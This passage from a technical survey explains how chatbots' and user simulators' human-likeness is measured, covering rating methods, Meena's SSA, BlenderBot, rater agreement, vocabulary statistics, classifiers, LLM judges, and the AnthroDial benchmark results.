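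The usual remedy is to shuffle the comparisons many times, recalculate the ratings from the start for each order, and average the results. In the example, the average over both orders is 1,000 for each chatbot, as it should be. *HAL*, which compared models before and after training for human-likeness, averaged ratings over 500 shuffles of 326 human comparisons. *HumorRank* (2026) uses the same method to rank language models by how well they write humour, and reports how much their ratings vary between orders.

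In the experiments for *Ranking Unraveled* (2024), shuffling the comparisons more times made the ratings steadier, but some models' ranks still changed, and the ranking also depended on K. The Bradley–Terry model instead finds the ratings that best fit all the comparisons at once, so their order has no effect. According to *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the replies of two models, uses it for this reason.

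With either method, what a rating means depends on the question the raters were asked. In the study of empathic communication, raters chose which conversation would make a person in difficulty feel more heard. A rating of 1,100 on that question measures something different from a rating of 1,100 for sounding human, but the two look the same in a table.

### Meena and the two questions that replaced "human-like"

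Google researchers built Meena, a chatbot trained on public social media conversations (Adiwardana, Luong et al., 2020, *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*). They wanted to measure how human-like it was but thought that asking this directly was too subjective, so they divided the question into two simpler ones.

Raters first decided whether a reply made sense in the conversation, and had to answer no if anything seemed off, including a factual error. If the reply made sense, they decided whether it was specific to what the other speaker had said. For example, if someone writes, "I love tennis," the reply "That's nice" makes sense but would fit dozens of other conversations, whereas a reply about Roger Federer is specific. A reply that didn't make sense automatically counted as not specific. The sensibleness and specificity average (SSA) is the average of the percentage of replies that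 made sense and the percentage that were specific.

Adiwardana and colleagues showed why the second question was necessary by building GenericBot, which answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a language model that was clearly more human-like. GenericBot had few chances to be wrong because it said so little. But none of its replies were specific, while 39% of DialoGPT's were, so the averages of the two scores were 35% for GenericBot and 51% for DialoGPT.

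As a check, the researchers also asked raters whether each reply looked like one a person might give. Across the chatbots and a human comparison group, the SSA explained 96% of the variation in those answers. The fit is very close, but a close fit is easier to get when the systems range from poor chatbots to real people. It doesn't show that the SSA could separate two good chatbots, or two replies from the same one.

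The full version of Meena scored 79% and people scored 86%. People's replies were sensible 97% of the time but specific much less often, which lowered their score.

The SSA also partly measures task quality, because a false statement doesn't count as sensible. The casual reply to the woman with a train to catch sounds more human than the stiff one, but a rater who did the arithmetic would have to mark it as not sensible and therefore not specific. The stiff reply gives the correct time and would pass both questions, so the SSA would rank it higher, even though most readers would find the casual one more human. Across whole chatbots, however, SSA scores closely matched people's judgments of human-likeness.

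### BlenderBot returns to the direct question

Later that year, Roller, Dinan and colleagues at Facebook (2020) went back to asking people directly. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, they objected that Google had not released the exact wording of its questions and that the SSA might not capture qualities such as empathy. They used the two ACUTE-Eval questions to compare conversations with their own chatbot, BlenderBot, to Google's published conversations with Meena. Raters chose BlenderBot 65% of the time for humanness and 75% for engagingness.

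The questions about humanness and engagingness didn't always favour the same version of BlenderBot. Roller and colleagues trained one version to avoid phrases that the model used more often than people do. This version beat Meena 70% of the time on humanness, compared with 65% for the standard version, but only 64% of the time on engagingness, compared with 75%. The difference in humanness may be due to chance.

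Raters chose BlenderBot over real people as more engaging in 49% of comparisons. Roller and colleagues warned that this result made it look much better than it was. Each conversation began with "Hi!" and often lasted only 14 messages, so it was mostly small talk. The researchers could easily get BlenderBot to make factual errors, but these rarely came up in the conversations that raters saw. BlenderBot also used "do you have" 110 times in 100 conversations, compared with six times in the same number of human messages. A rater who reads only one conversation can't notice this repetition.

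### Human-like but uninformative in Swedish

In a small study, *Building a Swedish Open-Domain Conversational Language Model*, Norlund and Stenbom (2021) measured both human-likeness and usefulness. They trained a model on Flashback, a large Swedish discussion forum. They then took 120 threads, kept the first posts of each and had the model write a new final post. Two groups of three raters read a mix of threads, some ending with the model's post and some with the original, and answered two questions: "Is there any indication that the last message was not written by a human?" and "Do you think that the last message adds information to the discussion?" The table gives the majority verdicts.

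| Final post by | Plausibly human | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 68% | 48% | 46% |
| Person | 95% | 83% | 83% |

The model scored 20 points higher on seeming human than on being informative. People's posts also had a gap of 12 points, so part of the model's gap is normal for a forum. About a fifth of the model's posts seemed human but added nothing, while only two of the 120 were informative without seeming human. Norlund and Stenbom suggest that a future study could therefore ask only about informativeness.

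These results are only a rough early measurement. All three raters agreed on human-likeness for 48% of the model's posts and on informativeness for 52%, compared with 79% and 74% for posts by people. Three people tossing coins would all agree 25% of the time. The raters also didn't have to check whether the information was true, so the study measured whether posts were useful to a discussion, not whether they were correct.

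### Why the same chatbots can get different results

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared several evaluation methods on the same versions of BlenderBot. One comparison was between the standard version and one trained only on Reddit discussions, without the later training on conversations. When raters chatted with both and chose between their replies at every turn, the standard version won 93% of the conversations on humanness. When other raters read whole conversations and chose between them, it won only 54%.

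Some of that difference comes from the counting. The 93% figure counts each conversation as a win for whichever chatbot won more turns, so a small lead counts as a full win. A simple average over the same replies gives 84%, still far above 54%. Smith and colleagues suspect that someone who has just written the previous message notices a reply that doesn't fit the conversation more easily than someone who reads the whole exchange afterwards.

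Reply length had the opposite pattern. Smith and colleagues compared BlenderBot, which had to write at least 20 tokens per reply, with the same model without that minimum. Raters who saw the two versions side by side found the longer replies more human 77% to 79% of the time. When raters judged each version separately, the equivalent figure was only 52% to 59%, probably because length is much harder to notice without a comparison.

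With the minimum reply length, BlenderBot won 65% of its comparisons with Meena on humanness, but without it only 46%. Researchers often treat a preference for longer replies as a bias to remove. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026), for example, required longer replies to win by a clearer margin, and also swapped the positions of the two replies in case raters favoured one side. But when raters are judging human-likeness, length can be evidence. People in the comparison conversations averaged 18 tokens per message, while BlenderBot averaged 21 with the minimum and 9.5 without it, so its longer replies were closer in length to what people wrote.

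The people who take part also affect the result. Smith and colleagues found that ratings of single chatbots depended heavily on the day they were collected, perhaps because different crowdworkers were available, so they had to test all the chatbots at the same time. The humans used for comparison also vary. When Roller and colleagues compared conversations between Google employees with conversations between paid strangers, raters found the employees more human 59% of the time. A chatbot can therefore come closer to "human level" when compared with less lively humans.

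Raters may not be answering the specific question they are asked. In the turn-by-turn comparisons, Smith and colleagues got similar win rates whether they asked which reply was more human, more interesting or preferable. The standard BlenderBot beat the Reddit version 93% of the time on both humanness and preference. The chatbots may have differed in all these ways, or raters may have picked the reply they liked whatever the question. When raters scored one chatbot at a time and saw all three questions together, they gave distinctly lower marks for interestingness. Their final ratings also seemed to depend more on the last few replies than on the early ones.

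Percentages of agreement can make raters look more consistent than they are. In a study by Ibrahim and colleagues, raters agreed 96% of the time on whether a chatbot message referred to a relationship between the user and the AI. But such references were rare, so raters could agree that often by answering "no" to almost every message. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, and here it was only 0.10. It was 0.11 for empathy and 0.62 for claims about a personal history, which are easier to recognise. For Meena's raters, alpha was 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity. Averaging enough ratings of a chatbot mostly cancels out random disagreements, but not a preference that most raters share, such as one for longer replies.

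Some researchers use disagreement among raters as the score. Inoue, Lala and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Objective Evaluation of Socially-Situated Conversational Robots*, recorded students talking to a robot that either ran by itself or relayed the voice of a hidden person. Five raters watched each one-minute clip, in which they could see and hear only the student, and guessed whether the student was talking to a human or a machine. The human-likeness score was the share who said "human". When a person was speaking through the robot, all five said "human" in only 10% of clips, and none did in 7%. A score of 0.6 means that three of the five raters said "human", and possibly none of them found the conversation partly human.

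## Scores computed without a human judge

Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, and they depend on who takes part, so many researchers compute the score with a program. Some programs measure how far a text is from human writing, some count human-like behaviours, and some use a language model to identify which text a person wrote. Researchers still need people to check whether these scores measure human-likeness.

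### Vocabulary compared with that of real users

*MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) scores user simulators, starting from 795 conversations with real users. For each conversation, a language model writes a short description of what the user wanted and how they behaved. The simulator plays the user from this description, while another model plays the assistant. The assistant can see the original conversation and stays close to it, so the simulator faces roughly the same situations as the real user did. The scores cover only the simulator's messages and don't depend on whether the user's problem gets solved.

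Three of the scores measure how varied the vocabulary is:

- MATTR (moving-average type–token ratio) is the share of different tokens in a window of 50, averaged over every position of the window.
- HD-D is the number of different tokens expected in a random sample of 42, divided by 42.
- Yule's K measures repetition, so a higher value means a less varied text.

The formula for Yule's K is

$$K = 10^4 \cdot \frac{\sum_i i^2 V_i - N}{N^2}$$

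N is the number of tokens, and V_i is the number of different tokens that occur exactly i times. If each word is one token, "no no no ok" has four tokens, with one word that occurs once and one that occurs three times. The sum is 1 + 9 = 10, and subtracting N leaves 6, so K is 10,000 × 6/16 = 3,750. Four different words would give a K of 0.

These values mean little on their own, because people repeat themselves more in some kinds of conversation than in others. Hathidara and colleagues therefore convert them to z-scores:

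$$z = \frac{m - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here m is the simulator's value in one conversation, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for real users in the same dataset. Suppose real users have an average MATTR of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A simulator with 0.88 gets a z-score of 1.6, meaning its vocabulary is more varied than the average user's. A simulator with 0.70 gets −2. The best score is 0, so having a more varied vocabulary than the average user isn't better.

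The published figure is an average over conversations, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. A simulator that scores 0.88 in half of its conversations and 0.72 in the other half has an average z-score of 0, although it never matches the average user. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) instead divides each statistic for the simulator's text by the same statistic for human text and measures how far the ratios are from 1. If one statistic is 20% too high and another 10% too low, the score is 1 − (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.85. The formula ignores the direction of each error, so the two don't cancel out.

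In one set of information-seeking conversations, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 used a more varied vocabulary than real users. In another set, every simulator's vocabulary was less varied than that of real users, but the measures are less reliable there because the users' messages were so short.

### A classifier trained to recognise the machine

Researchers can also train a classifier to find the differences between human and model text instead of choosing statistics in advance. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open-weight models write one-sentence replies to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit, each in the style of a particular user. They mixed these with an equal number of human replies and trained BERT, an older language model often used for classification, to tell them apart. The score is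 the share of new replies that the classifier labels correctly. Guessing would score about 50%, so a score closer to 50% means more human-like text.

When the prompt included a description of the user's interests and style, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model and site. Pagan and colleagues then tested the effect of each addition to the prompt before fine-tuning the models on human replies.

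| Addition | Effect on the classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Description of the user | Little change, sometimes an increase |
| Ten of the user's earlier replies | About 2% to 6% lower |
| Related earlier posts by the user | A further 2% to 10% lower |
| Fine-tuning | Lower for some models, much higher for others |

The persona descriptions failed, although a persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate in Jones and Bergen's three-party test. That prompt included an instruction to use slang, and the judges were people, who mostly looked at style and tone. A model can learn how long someone's words usually are from ten real replies, but not from a description of that person's interests.

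Base models were harder to detect than models post-trained to follow instructions. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters was no harder to detect than one with 8 billion. This suggests that post-training gives text a recognisable style that persists in larger models, though most of the models tested were small and none was proprietary.

Pagan and colleagues also generated 20 replies to each post and kept the one that a second classifier scored as most human-like. This usually lowered BERT's accuracy by another 5 to 10 percentage points, but never to 50%. They then kept the reply closest in meaning to the user's actual reply instead, on a scale where 1 means the same. On Reddit, the median similarity was 0.36 when they chose for meaning and 0.19 when they chose for human-likeness.

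Pagan and colleagues call this a trade-off between sounding human and saying what a human would say. However, the two methods picked the same reply 5% to 10% of the time, and chance would give 5%. If the two qualities were strongly opposed, the overlap should have been below chance, so they may be mostly unrelated. Similarity to one person's reply also doesn't measure task quality, because a political post has no single correct reply.

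A classifier's score depends on the machine text in its training data. *ConvApparel* (2026) trains a classifier on conversations from humans and several simulators, then scores a conversation by the classifier's estimated probability that it is human. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) includes a classifier trained against one basic simulator, and cautions that its score is "not calibrated human-likeness". A new simulator could score well by avoiding the basic simulator's faults, even if it had obvious faults of its own.

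### Counts of human-like behaviours

Ibrahim and colleagues built AnthroBench, which counts instances of the 14 human-like behaviours described earlier. They wrote 120 opening questions, including "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?", and adapted each to eight situations, such as planning a trip or coping with burnout. Gemini 1.5 Pro plays the user and holds a five-turn conversation from each of the 960 openings, which gives 4,800 messages for every chatbot tested.

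Three LLM judges check each message for 13 of the behaviours, one at a time. Each judge answers three times, and its most common answer is used. A behaviour counts as present if at least two judges find it. A simple program counts first-person pronouns, which are the remaining behaviour. The resulting profile gives the share of messages containing each behaviour.

The four chatbots tested, all from 2024, had similar profiles. They used many first-person pronouns and often validated the user's feelings, and they showed more such behaviour in conversations about friendship and life coaching. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the first turn, so a single-turn test would have missed them.

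The simulated user's higher rating for human-likeness (4.46, against 3.47 for the chatbots) probably comes more from the instructions than from the models, since Gemini 1.5 Pro was both the simulated user and one of the four chatbots. The simulator had instructions to play a human, write briefly and avoid flattery. The simulator's high rating makes the conversations more believable, but it doesn't show that real users would ask a chatbot about its childhood. When the researchers used other models as the user, the frequencies of the behaviours changed, but relationship-building remained the most common group, apart from pronouns.

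Thirty-seven people labelled a sample of 924 exchanges to check the judges. The judges' precision, roughly the share of their labels that matched the human majority, was 96% for claims about personal relationships but only 64% for empathy. The people agreed with each other about empathy just 56% of the time, so the judges had no clear standard to match. This makes the total for relationship-building less reliable, since it includes empathy.

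In the experiment with two versions of Gemini, participants gave higher ratings to the version with many of the behaviours and more often described it in words that suit a person. But the researchers' prompts changed all the behaviours at once, so the experiment doesn't show which ones mattered.

AnthroBench also excludes style by design. The message "lol no way, leave at 1:15" contains none of the 14 behaviours, yet most readers would probably find it more human than a polite paragraph of sympathy.

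### Language models that pick the human text

An LLM judge can take both style and content into account. In an early version of this approach, Duan, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *BotChat*, gave 14 models the first two lines of real conversations and had each model write both sides until there were 16 messages. GPT-4 then judged the results in three ways:

- It read one conversation and said whether a chatbot had taken part and, if so, which message gave it away.
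- It compared the conversation with one that GPT-4 had written.
- It compared the conversation with the real one that had the same opening.

With the first method, GPT-4 found no sign of a chatbot in over 65% of its own 16-message conversations. The next best models were Vicuna-13B with 55% and InternLM-20B with 36%. When compared with the real conversations, GPT-4's conversations won 25.7% of the time, lost 29.0%, and tied the rest.

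GPT-4 may have favoured its own writing when judging. Its judging instructions also listed very long messages as a sign of AI, which counted against Claude 2, whose messages averaged 197 tokens compared with 31 for GPT-4. The models had been told to be brief, so the scores partly measured whether they followed that instruction.

Hathidara and colleagues also use three scores from an LLM judge, in addition to their vocabulary measures.

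| Score | What the judge sees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GTEval | The real and the simulated conversation, labelled | Similarity of the two users, from 0 to 1 |
| Pairwise indistinguishability | Both conversations, unlabelled and in random order | Share of choices for the simulator, with a tie as half |
| Rubric-and-Reason | Only the simulated conversation and a short rubric | Share of "yes" verdicts on whether the user seems real |

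The first of these shares its name with BotChat's comparison against real conversations, but it gives a degree of similarity instead of a winner. *HAL* uses a judge differently, turning the judge's reasons for its verdicts into a list of traits to score. Other researchers apply the rubric only after a validity check is passed.

The ideal pairwise score is 0.5. A higher score means the judge prefers the simulator to real people, so the judge can still tell them apart. *SimulatorArena* (2025) uses a similar test and treats accuracy well above or below 50% as evidence of a noticeable difference.

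Hathidara and colleagues found that a simulator can sound more human while behaving less like the user it is meant to copy. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4 only a short topic instead of the full description, its pairwise score in one dataset rose from 0.62 to 0.84, but its similarity to the real user fell from 0.21 to 0.19. In another dataset, a real user gave some facts about who was faster than whom and asked whether Joe was faster than Mark. GPT-4o, given only the topic, asked whether Usain Bolt or a cheetah was faster, a question that a person might well ask but that differs from the real user's.

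The judge's scores also conflicted with the vocabulary measures. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 got the highest scores from the judge in every dataset, but Claude's vocabulary was generally more varied than that of real users. GPT-4o matched real users' vocabulary more closely but got lower scores from the judge.

### Checking the judges

Hathidara and colleagues run two controls, in which the judge compares a real conversation with itself and a simulated conversation with itself. In both cases, the similarity score should be close to 1 and the pairwise score close to 0.5. If identical conversations get a similarity of only 0.9, a simulator that scores 0.85 is closer to the maximum than it seems. But these controls can't show whether a judge prefers long messages or text from its own model family, because the two texts it compares are identical.

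The researchers also use the controls to rescale the pairwise score w:

$$s = \frac{w - \mu_{PP}}{\mu_{HH} - \mu_{PP}}$$

μ_HH is the average score when the judge compares real conversations with themselves, μ_PP is the average for simulated ones, and the result can't go below 0 or above 1. A good judge gives about 0.5 in both controls, so the formula divides by almost nothing. If the controls come out at 0.51 and 0.49, a simulator with 0.49 gets a rescaled score of 0 and one with 0.51 gets a perfect 1. The original score is easier to interpret.

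When GPT-4o played the user, its similarity score ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81 depending on the judge, and was highest when GPT-4o was also the judge. In the pairwise test, judgments by GPT-4o and GPT-5 also favored it over real users, while those by Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed little difference or favored the real users. Repeating the evaluation with the same judge barely changed the scores, so a consistent result can still depend on the choice of judge.

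To compare the judge with people, human annotators scored 50 to 100 conversations for each of four combinations of simulator and dataset. Their scores correlated with Claude Sonnet 4's at 0.61 to 0.70 for similarity and 0.53 to 0.67 for the pairwise test, which is fairly good agreement for such a subjective question. But each correlation covers only one simulator's conversations, so it doesn't show that people would rank the six simulators in the same order as the judge.

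Agreement was lower in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026). On 50 samples of everyday dialogue, Claude Opus 4.5's scores correlated with human scores at only 0.34 for intentionality and 0.35 for style. Opus 4.5 is newer than Claude Sonnet 4, so the lower agreement probably comes from the questions or the material.

In *BotChat*, people and model judges compared pairs of conversations and could choose either one or call a tie. GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and the other five judges agreed 33% to 41% of the time. People called a tie in 34% of cases, so a judge that always answered "tie" would have agreed with them that often. PandaLM, a model made specifically for judging, answered "tie" 98% of the time and agreed with people in 34% of cases.

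The pilot study *Comparing Automatic Metrics with Human Perceptions* compared an automatic score for anthropomorphism in model outputs with users' impressions of three chatbots built for the study. The two were not well aligned. Three chatbots are too few to show that the metric fails in general, but the result is a reason not to assume that a metric developed for text will predict how people see a chatbot after talking to it. Users may also react to things that no single message contains, such as whether the chatbot remembers what they told it.

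### Differences that readers miss and programs find

Programs can sometimes identify machine text much better than people can. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators compared real and simulated users in coding sessions and mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, not significantly different from chance. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), simple classifiers separated real users from simulated ones with 91% to 99.6% accuracy, depending on the simulator. The two studies used different conversations, so the gap between people and programs may be smaller than these figures suggest.

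A classifier can combine many cues that are too weak for a reader to notice. Suppose there are 25 cues, such as average word length and the number of commas, and each one alone gives the right answer 60% of the time. If the cues are independent and the classifier follows the majority, it will be right about 85% of the time. Real cues overlap, which reduces the gain, but a classifier can also learn which ones to weight more heavily from thousands of labelled examples. The judge in a Turing-type test usually has no labelled examples to learn from.

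In Pagan and colleagues' study, hashtags and emojis helped identify machine-written posts on X when the prompt contained only a description of the user. With the best prompts, average word length became the most important cue on all three sites, though few readers would notice that a stranger's words were slightly too long. Differences in emotional tone also remained. If simulated voters are all slightly too cheerful, a study of political arguments could reach the wrong conclusion even though every message looks real.

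Recent language models can also find differences that people miss. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Claude Opus 4.6 picked the conversation between two humans 78% of the time and GPT-5.5 76%. Human interrogators were right 55% of the time in the 557 games from Jones and Bergen's experiments that *HAL* analysed. The two sets of games may differ in difficulty, but these models are clearly much better judges than GPT-4o was.

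Such a judge may still detect a model that closely matches a person's style. In *MIMESIS* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored 3.92 out of 5 for similarity to real users' writing style, compared with 3.70 for a small model trained as a user simulator. But the small model's conversations were harder for the judge to distinguish from real ones. For Claude, the judge's accuracy was 42 percentage points from chance.

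Automatic scores can also fail to reflect problems that any reader would notice. HD-D and Yule's K depend only on how often each token occurs, so shuffling a message's words doesn't change its scores. If a chatbot mentioned being an AI in one conversation out of 100, its average vocabulary score would hardly change, but the person in that conversation would know at once. Li and colleagues tested nine AI models on judging whether speakers were human. The models were right 45% of the time on average, and the best reached 63%, compared with 73% for human listeners. Several models classified almost every speaker as human.

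## Human-likeness scores and pass rates in open-weight and proprietary models

AnthroDial is a benchmark for Chinese private messaging in which an LLM judge scores how much a model chats like a person. Song and colleagues tested 16 systems with it in July 2026, and Liu and colleagues published a revised version in September. Both papers report an average score and a pass rate for each model, and the two can differ widely. In July, GPT-5.5 averaged 96.8 out of 100 but passed only 25% of its conversations.

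### How AnthroDial scores a conversation

The tested model plays one of two invented characters, and a fixed reference model plays the other. Each of the 50 situations has its own pair of characters, and the tested model plays each character once, for a total of 100 conversations. A conversation can last 8 to 25 minutes of simulated time, and the tested model doesn't have to wait its turn. It drafts a message and chooses when to send it. If the other character sends a message first, the tested model can keep, rewrite or drop its draft.

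Any of seven fatal faults sets the score to 0:

- mentioning that one is an AI or can't act like a real person
- claiming to send or receive pictures, voice messages, files or links in a text-only chat
- claiming to see or sit beside the other character, who is somewhere else
- producing output with missing or malformed fields
- copying an earlier message exactly
- contradicting a fixed fact about the character, such as age or occupation
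- giving clearly illegal or dangerous advice

Three other faults, such as claiming to have changed someone's order, count as major but not fatal. The program that checks for fatal faults mainly looks for fixed patterns, which work well for catching copied messages or the words "language model". Dangerous advice has no fixed pattern, so a conversation that contains some may pass this check and only lose points afterwards.

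The open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B judges valid conversations by answering a yes-or-no checklist. It reads each message with the five turns before it, then reads the whole conversation once.

| Scope | Dimension | Weight | Examples of checkboxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each message | Naturalness | 13 | Everyday wording, no assistant tone |
| Each message | Concision | 9 | Suitable length, no over-explaining |
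| Each message | Persona | 14 | Language fits the character's age and education |
| Each message | Knowledge limits | 8 | No excess expertise, unsure about weak topics |
| Each message | Rhythm | 8 | Plausible timing and number of messages |
| Conversation | Context consistency | 14 | No repeated questions, facts stay coherent |
| Conversation | Situation and relationship | 10 | Tone and boundaries suit the relationship |
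| Conversation | Emotional fit | 11 | Notices feelings, comforts before solving |
| Conversation | Initiative | 9 | Asks, shares or proposes something |
| Conversation | Development | 4 | Both characters contribute, the chat moves forward |

A dimension's score is the share of its checkboxes that pass. The weighted average of the first five dimensions, taken over all the model's messages, is S_turn, and the weighted average of the other five is S_dialogue. The final score is

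$$S = 100 \cdot (0.5\,S_{\text{turn}} + 0.5\,S_{\text{dialogue}})$$

A conversation gets a strict pass only if it meets every checkbox, both for each message and for the whole conversation. Suppose the model sends eight messages and one of them sounds like an assistant. That message fails one of the five naturalness checkboxes. Naturalness makes up a quarter of the message's score, so the message scores 0.95. The conversation still scores about 99.7, but it doesn't get a strict pass.

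The human-likeness score and the strict pass rate summarise the same checkboxes in different ways, so a difference between them isn't evidence about task quality.

### Why high scores go with low pass rates

The table shows the five strongest models that Song and colleagues did not train. "Thinking" means the model writes out its reasoning before it replies.

| Model | Weights | Score | Messages that pass | Whole-conversation checks passed | Strict pass rate |
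|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | proprietary | 97.3 | 82% | 87% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | proprietary | 96.8 | 80% | 90% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | open | 96.5 | 82% | 71% | 22% |
| Qwen3.5-397B (thinking) | open | 96.3 | 87% | 60% | 18% |
| Claude-Opus-4-8 | proprietary | 95.5 | 79% | 52% | 10% |

Gemini's and Claude's scores are within two points of each other, but Gemini's pass rate is more than three times Claude's. Each message has about 20 checkboxes, and so does the conversation as a whole, so a model has to pass roughly 190 checks in an eight-message conversation. If it passes each one 99% of the time and the failures are independent, it will pass all of them in about 15% of conversations (0.99^190), even though its average score is 99.

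The same calculation works with whole messages. In the best system that Song and colleagues trained, 88% of messages pass every check. If failures were independent, all the messages would pass in 0.88^8, or about 36%, of eight-message conversations. The system passes the judge's whole-conversation checks 83% of the time, which would lower the result to 30%. The actual figure is 39%, probably because failures tend to occur together in the same conversations, or because the conversations have fewer than eight messages.

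A model can therefore also raise its pass rate by sending fewer messages. If each message passes 88% of the time, a four-message conversation passes all its per-message checks 60% of the time, compared with 36% for an eight-message one. The rubric partly guards against this by requiring initiative and a conversation that develops.

The human-likeness score and the pass rate can rank models differently. Qwen3.5-397B without thinking scored 94.8 to Claude's 95.5, but passed 12% of its conversations to Claude's 10%. The two measures diverged more clearly in conversations about technology, where the best of the trained systems averaged 98.8 but passed none, though there were only six.

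With 100 conversations per model, small differences in pass rate could be due to chance. Gemini's 32% is compatible with a true rate from about 24% to 42%, which includes GPT-5.5's 25%. Gemini's lead over Claude is too large to be explained by sampling error.

The July pass rates cover only valid conversations, so multiplying each by the share of conversations that were valid gives the rate for all conversations. The correction is small. For example, one trained model's rate of 18.37% corresponds to 18 passes in 98 valid conversations, or 18% of all 100. Song and colleagues warn that several models had low valid rates, but their percentages imply a valid rate of at least 91% for every system and 100% for the five in the table.

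### Open-weight and proprietary models by dimension

The next table gives the share of messages or conversations that passed every checkbox in a dimension. The last two columns show Qwen models with 9 and 27 billion parameters that Song and colleagues trained for this kind of chat.

| Dimension | Gemini-3.5-Flash | GPT-5.5 | Claude-Opus-4-8 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.5-397B (thinking) | Trained 9B | Trained 27B |
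|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 94% | 91% | 89% | 94% | 97% | 96% | 96% |
| Concision | 94% | 92% | 97% | 92% | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Persona | 89% | 87% | 85% | 88% | 92% | 89% | 94% |
| Knowledge limits | 97% | 94% | 96% | 97% | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| Rhythm | 95% | 92% | 97% | 92% | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| Context consistency | 91% | 96% | 66% | 72% | 64% | 49% | 95% |
| Situation and relationship | 97% | 98% | 92% | 96% | 92% | 80% | 98% |
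| Emotional fit | 99% | 99% | 97% | 99% | 99% | 86% | 98% |
| Initiative | 95% | 95% | 77% | 98% | 94% | 74% | 88% |
| Development | 98% | 97% | 90% | 96% | 91% | 78% | 99% |

Open-weight models are at least as good as proprietary ones at writing single messages. Qwen3.5-397B beat all three proprietary models on naturalness, concision, persona and rhythm. The largest gap is in context consistency, where Gemini and GPT-5.5 did much better than both open-weight models. But Claude, the third proprietary model, did about as badly as Qwen3.5-397B on context consistency, and it showed much less initiative than the other four models. So the results don't show a general advantage for proprietary models.

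Qwen3.5-397B was also the judge, so it may have favoured its own style. The September paper provides some evidence against this, because human annotators and the Qwen judge both gave Qwen3.5-397B an average of 0.941 on everyday chat, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Song and colleagues tested four untrained Qwen models with and without thinking. Thinking improved context consistency in all four. In the 27B model, context consistency rose from 0.67 to 0.90, but concision fell from 0.97 to 0.94 and naturalness fell slightly. In a 35B mixture-of-experts model, thinking raised the average score from 90.0 to 91.6 but lowered the strict pass rate from 6.6% to 3.0%. Planning a reply seems to help a model stay consistent with what the characters have said, but it can also make the messages too long.

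The trained 9B model shows the clearest gap between the quality of single messages and that of whole conversations. It had the highest average scores of all 16 systems on naturalness, concision and rhythm, although its lead on naturalness was tiny, but it scored only 0.71 on context consistency. Any one of its messages would probably seem fine to a reader, but in half of its conversations it repeated a question, got a fact wrong or otherwise lost track, and turn-by-turn ratings would miss much of this.

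### What training changed in July

Song and colleagues started with supervised fine-tuning on conversations that passed the gate, met every whole-conversation criterion and scored above 0.9 for their messages. They also included some repaired conversations. They then used reinforcement learning with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several conversations that the model writes for the same situation.

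The reward for the messages, and separately for the whole conversation, has the form

$$R_G = 0.9\sum_k \alpha_k s_k + 0.1\prod_k a_k$$

Here s_k is the score on dimension k, α_k is its weight, and a_k is 1 if all its checkboxes pass and 0 otherwise, so the product is a bonus for a perfect result. Part of the reward uses fixed weights, and part uses weights that rise for dimensions on which the model has been weak. The weight is multiplied by 0.50 for a dimension with an estimated ability of 0.70 and by 0.22 for one at 0.98. Another factor reduces the weight when the current score is far from the model's usual level, so that training concentrates on skills within reach.

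| Strict pass rate | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, no thinking | 0% | 13% | 18.37% |
| 27B, thinking | 16% | 19% | 39% |

The trained 27B model had the highest pass rate in the benchmark at 39%, up from 19% before training. With 100 conversations per model, its lead over Gemini's 32% could easily be due to chance, but the increase from training is too large for that.

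In the 9B model, reinforcement learning raised the per-message score from 0.966 to 0.983, but the whole-conversation score slipped from 0.871 to 0.865. One likely reason is that the reward gives 70% of its weight to single messages, compared with 50% in the benchmark. The 27B model's whole-conversation score barely changed, but the share of conversations that passed every check for initiative fell from 97% to 88%. Shorter and more casual messages may leave less room for questions and suggestions.

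Song and colleagues also write that reinforcement learning used the same pairs of characters and situations as the benchmark, with the same validity gate and judges. The trained models' improvement therefore shows that the method can teach a model to satisfy these judges in these situations, but not how well the models would do with new characters or other judges.

### The September version

Liu and colleagues extended AnthroDial to three settings. Everyday chat has 50 invented situations, much like the July benchmark. Game chat has 59 situations reconstructed from conversations that a game company had collected, and long-horizon character chat has 50 reconstructed from public Chinese dialogues. A situation passes only if the model produces a valid conversation and reaches the score threshold in both roles. If a model succeeded 80% of the time in each role, and the results for the two roles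 were independent, it would pass 64% of situations.

The table gives the pass rates at thresholds of 0.85 and 0.95, in that order.

| Model | Everyday chat | Long-horizon character | Game chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 94% / 78% | 98% / 86% | 24% / 0% |
| Gemini-3.5 Flash | 98% / 76% | 90% / 76% | 29% / 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 64% / 30% | 96% / 90% | 0% / 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 94% / 52% | 78% / 52% | 0% / 0% |
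| Qwen3.5-397B | 86% / 44% | 36% / 16% | 25% / 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 60% / 14% | 8% / 0% | 10% / 0% |
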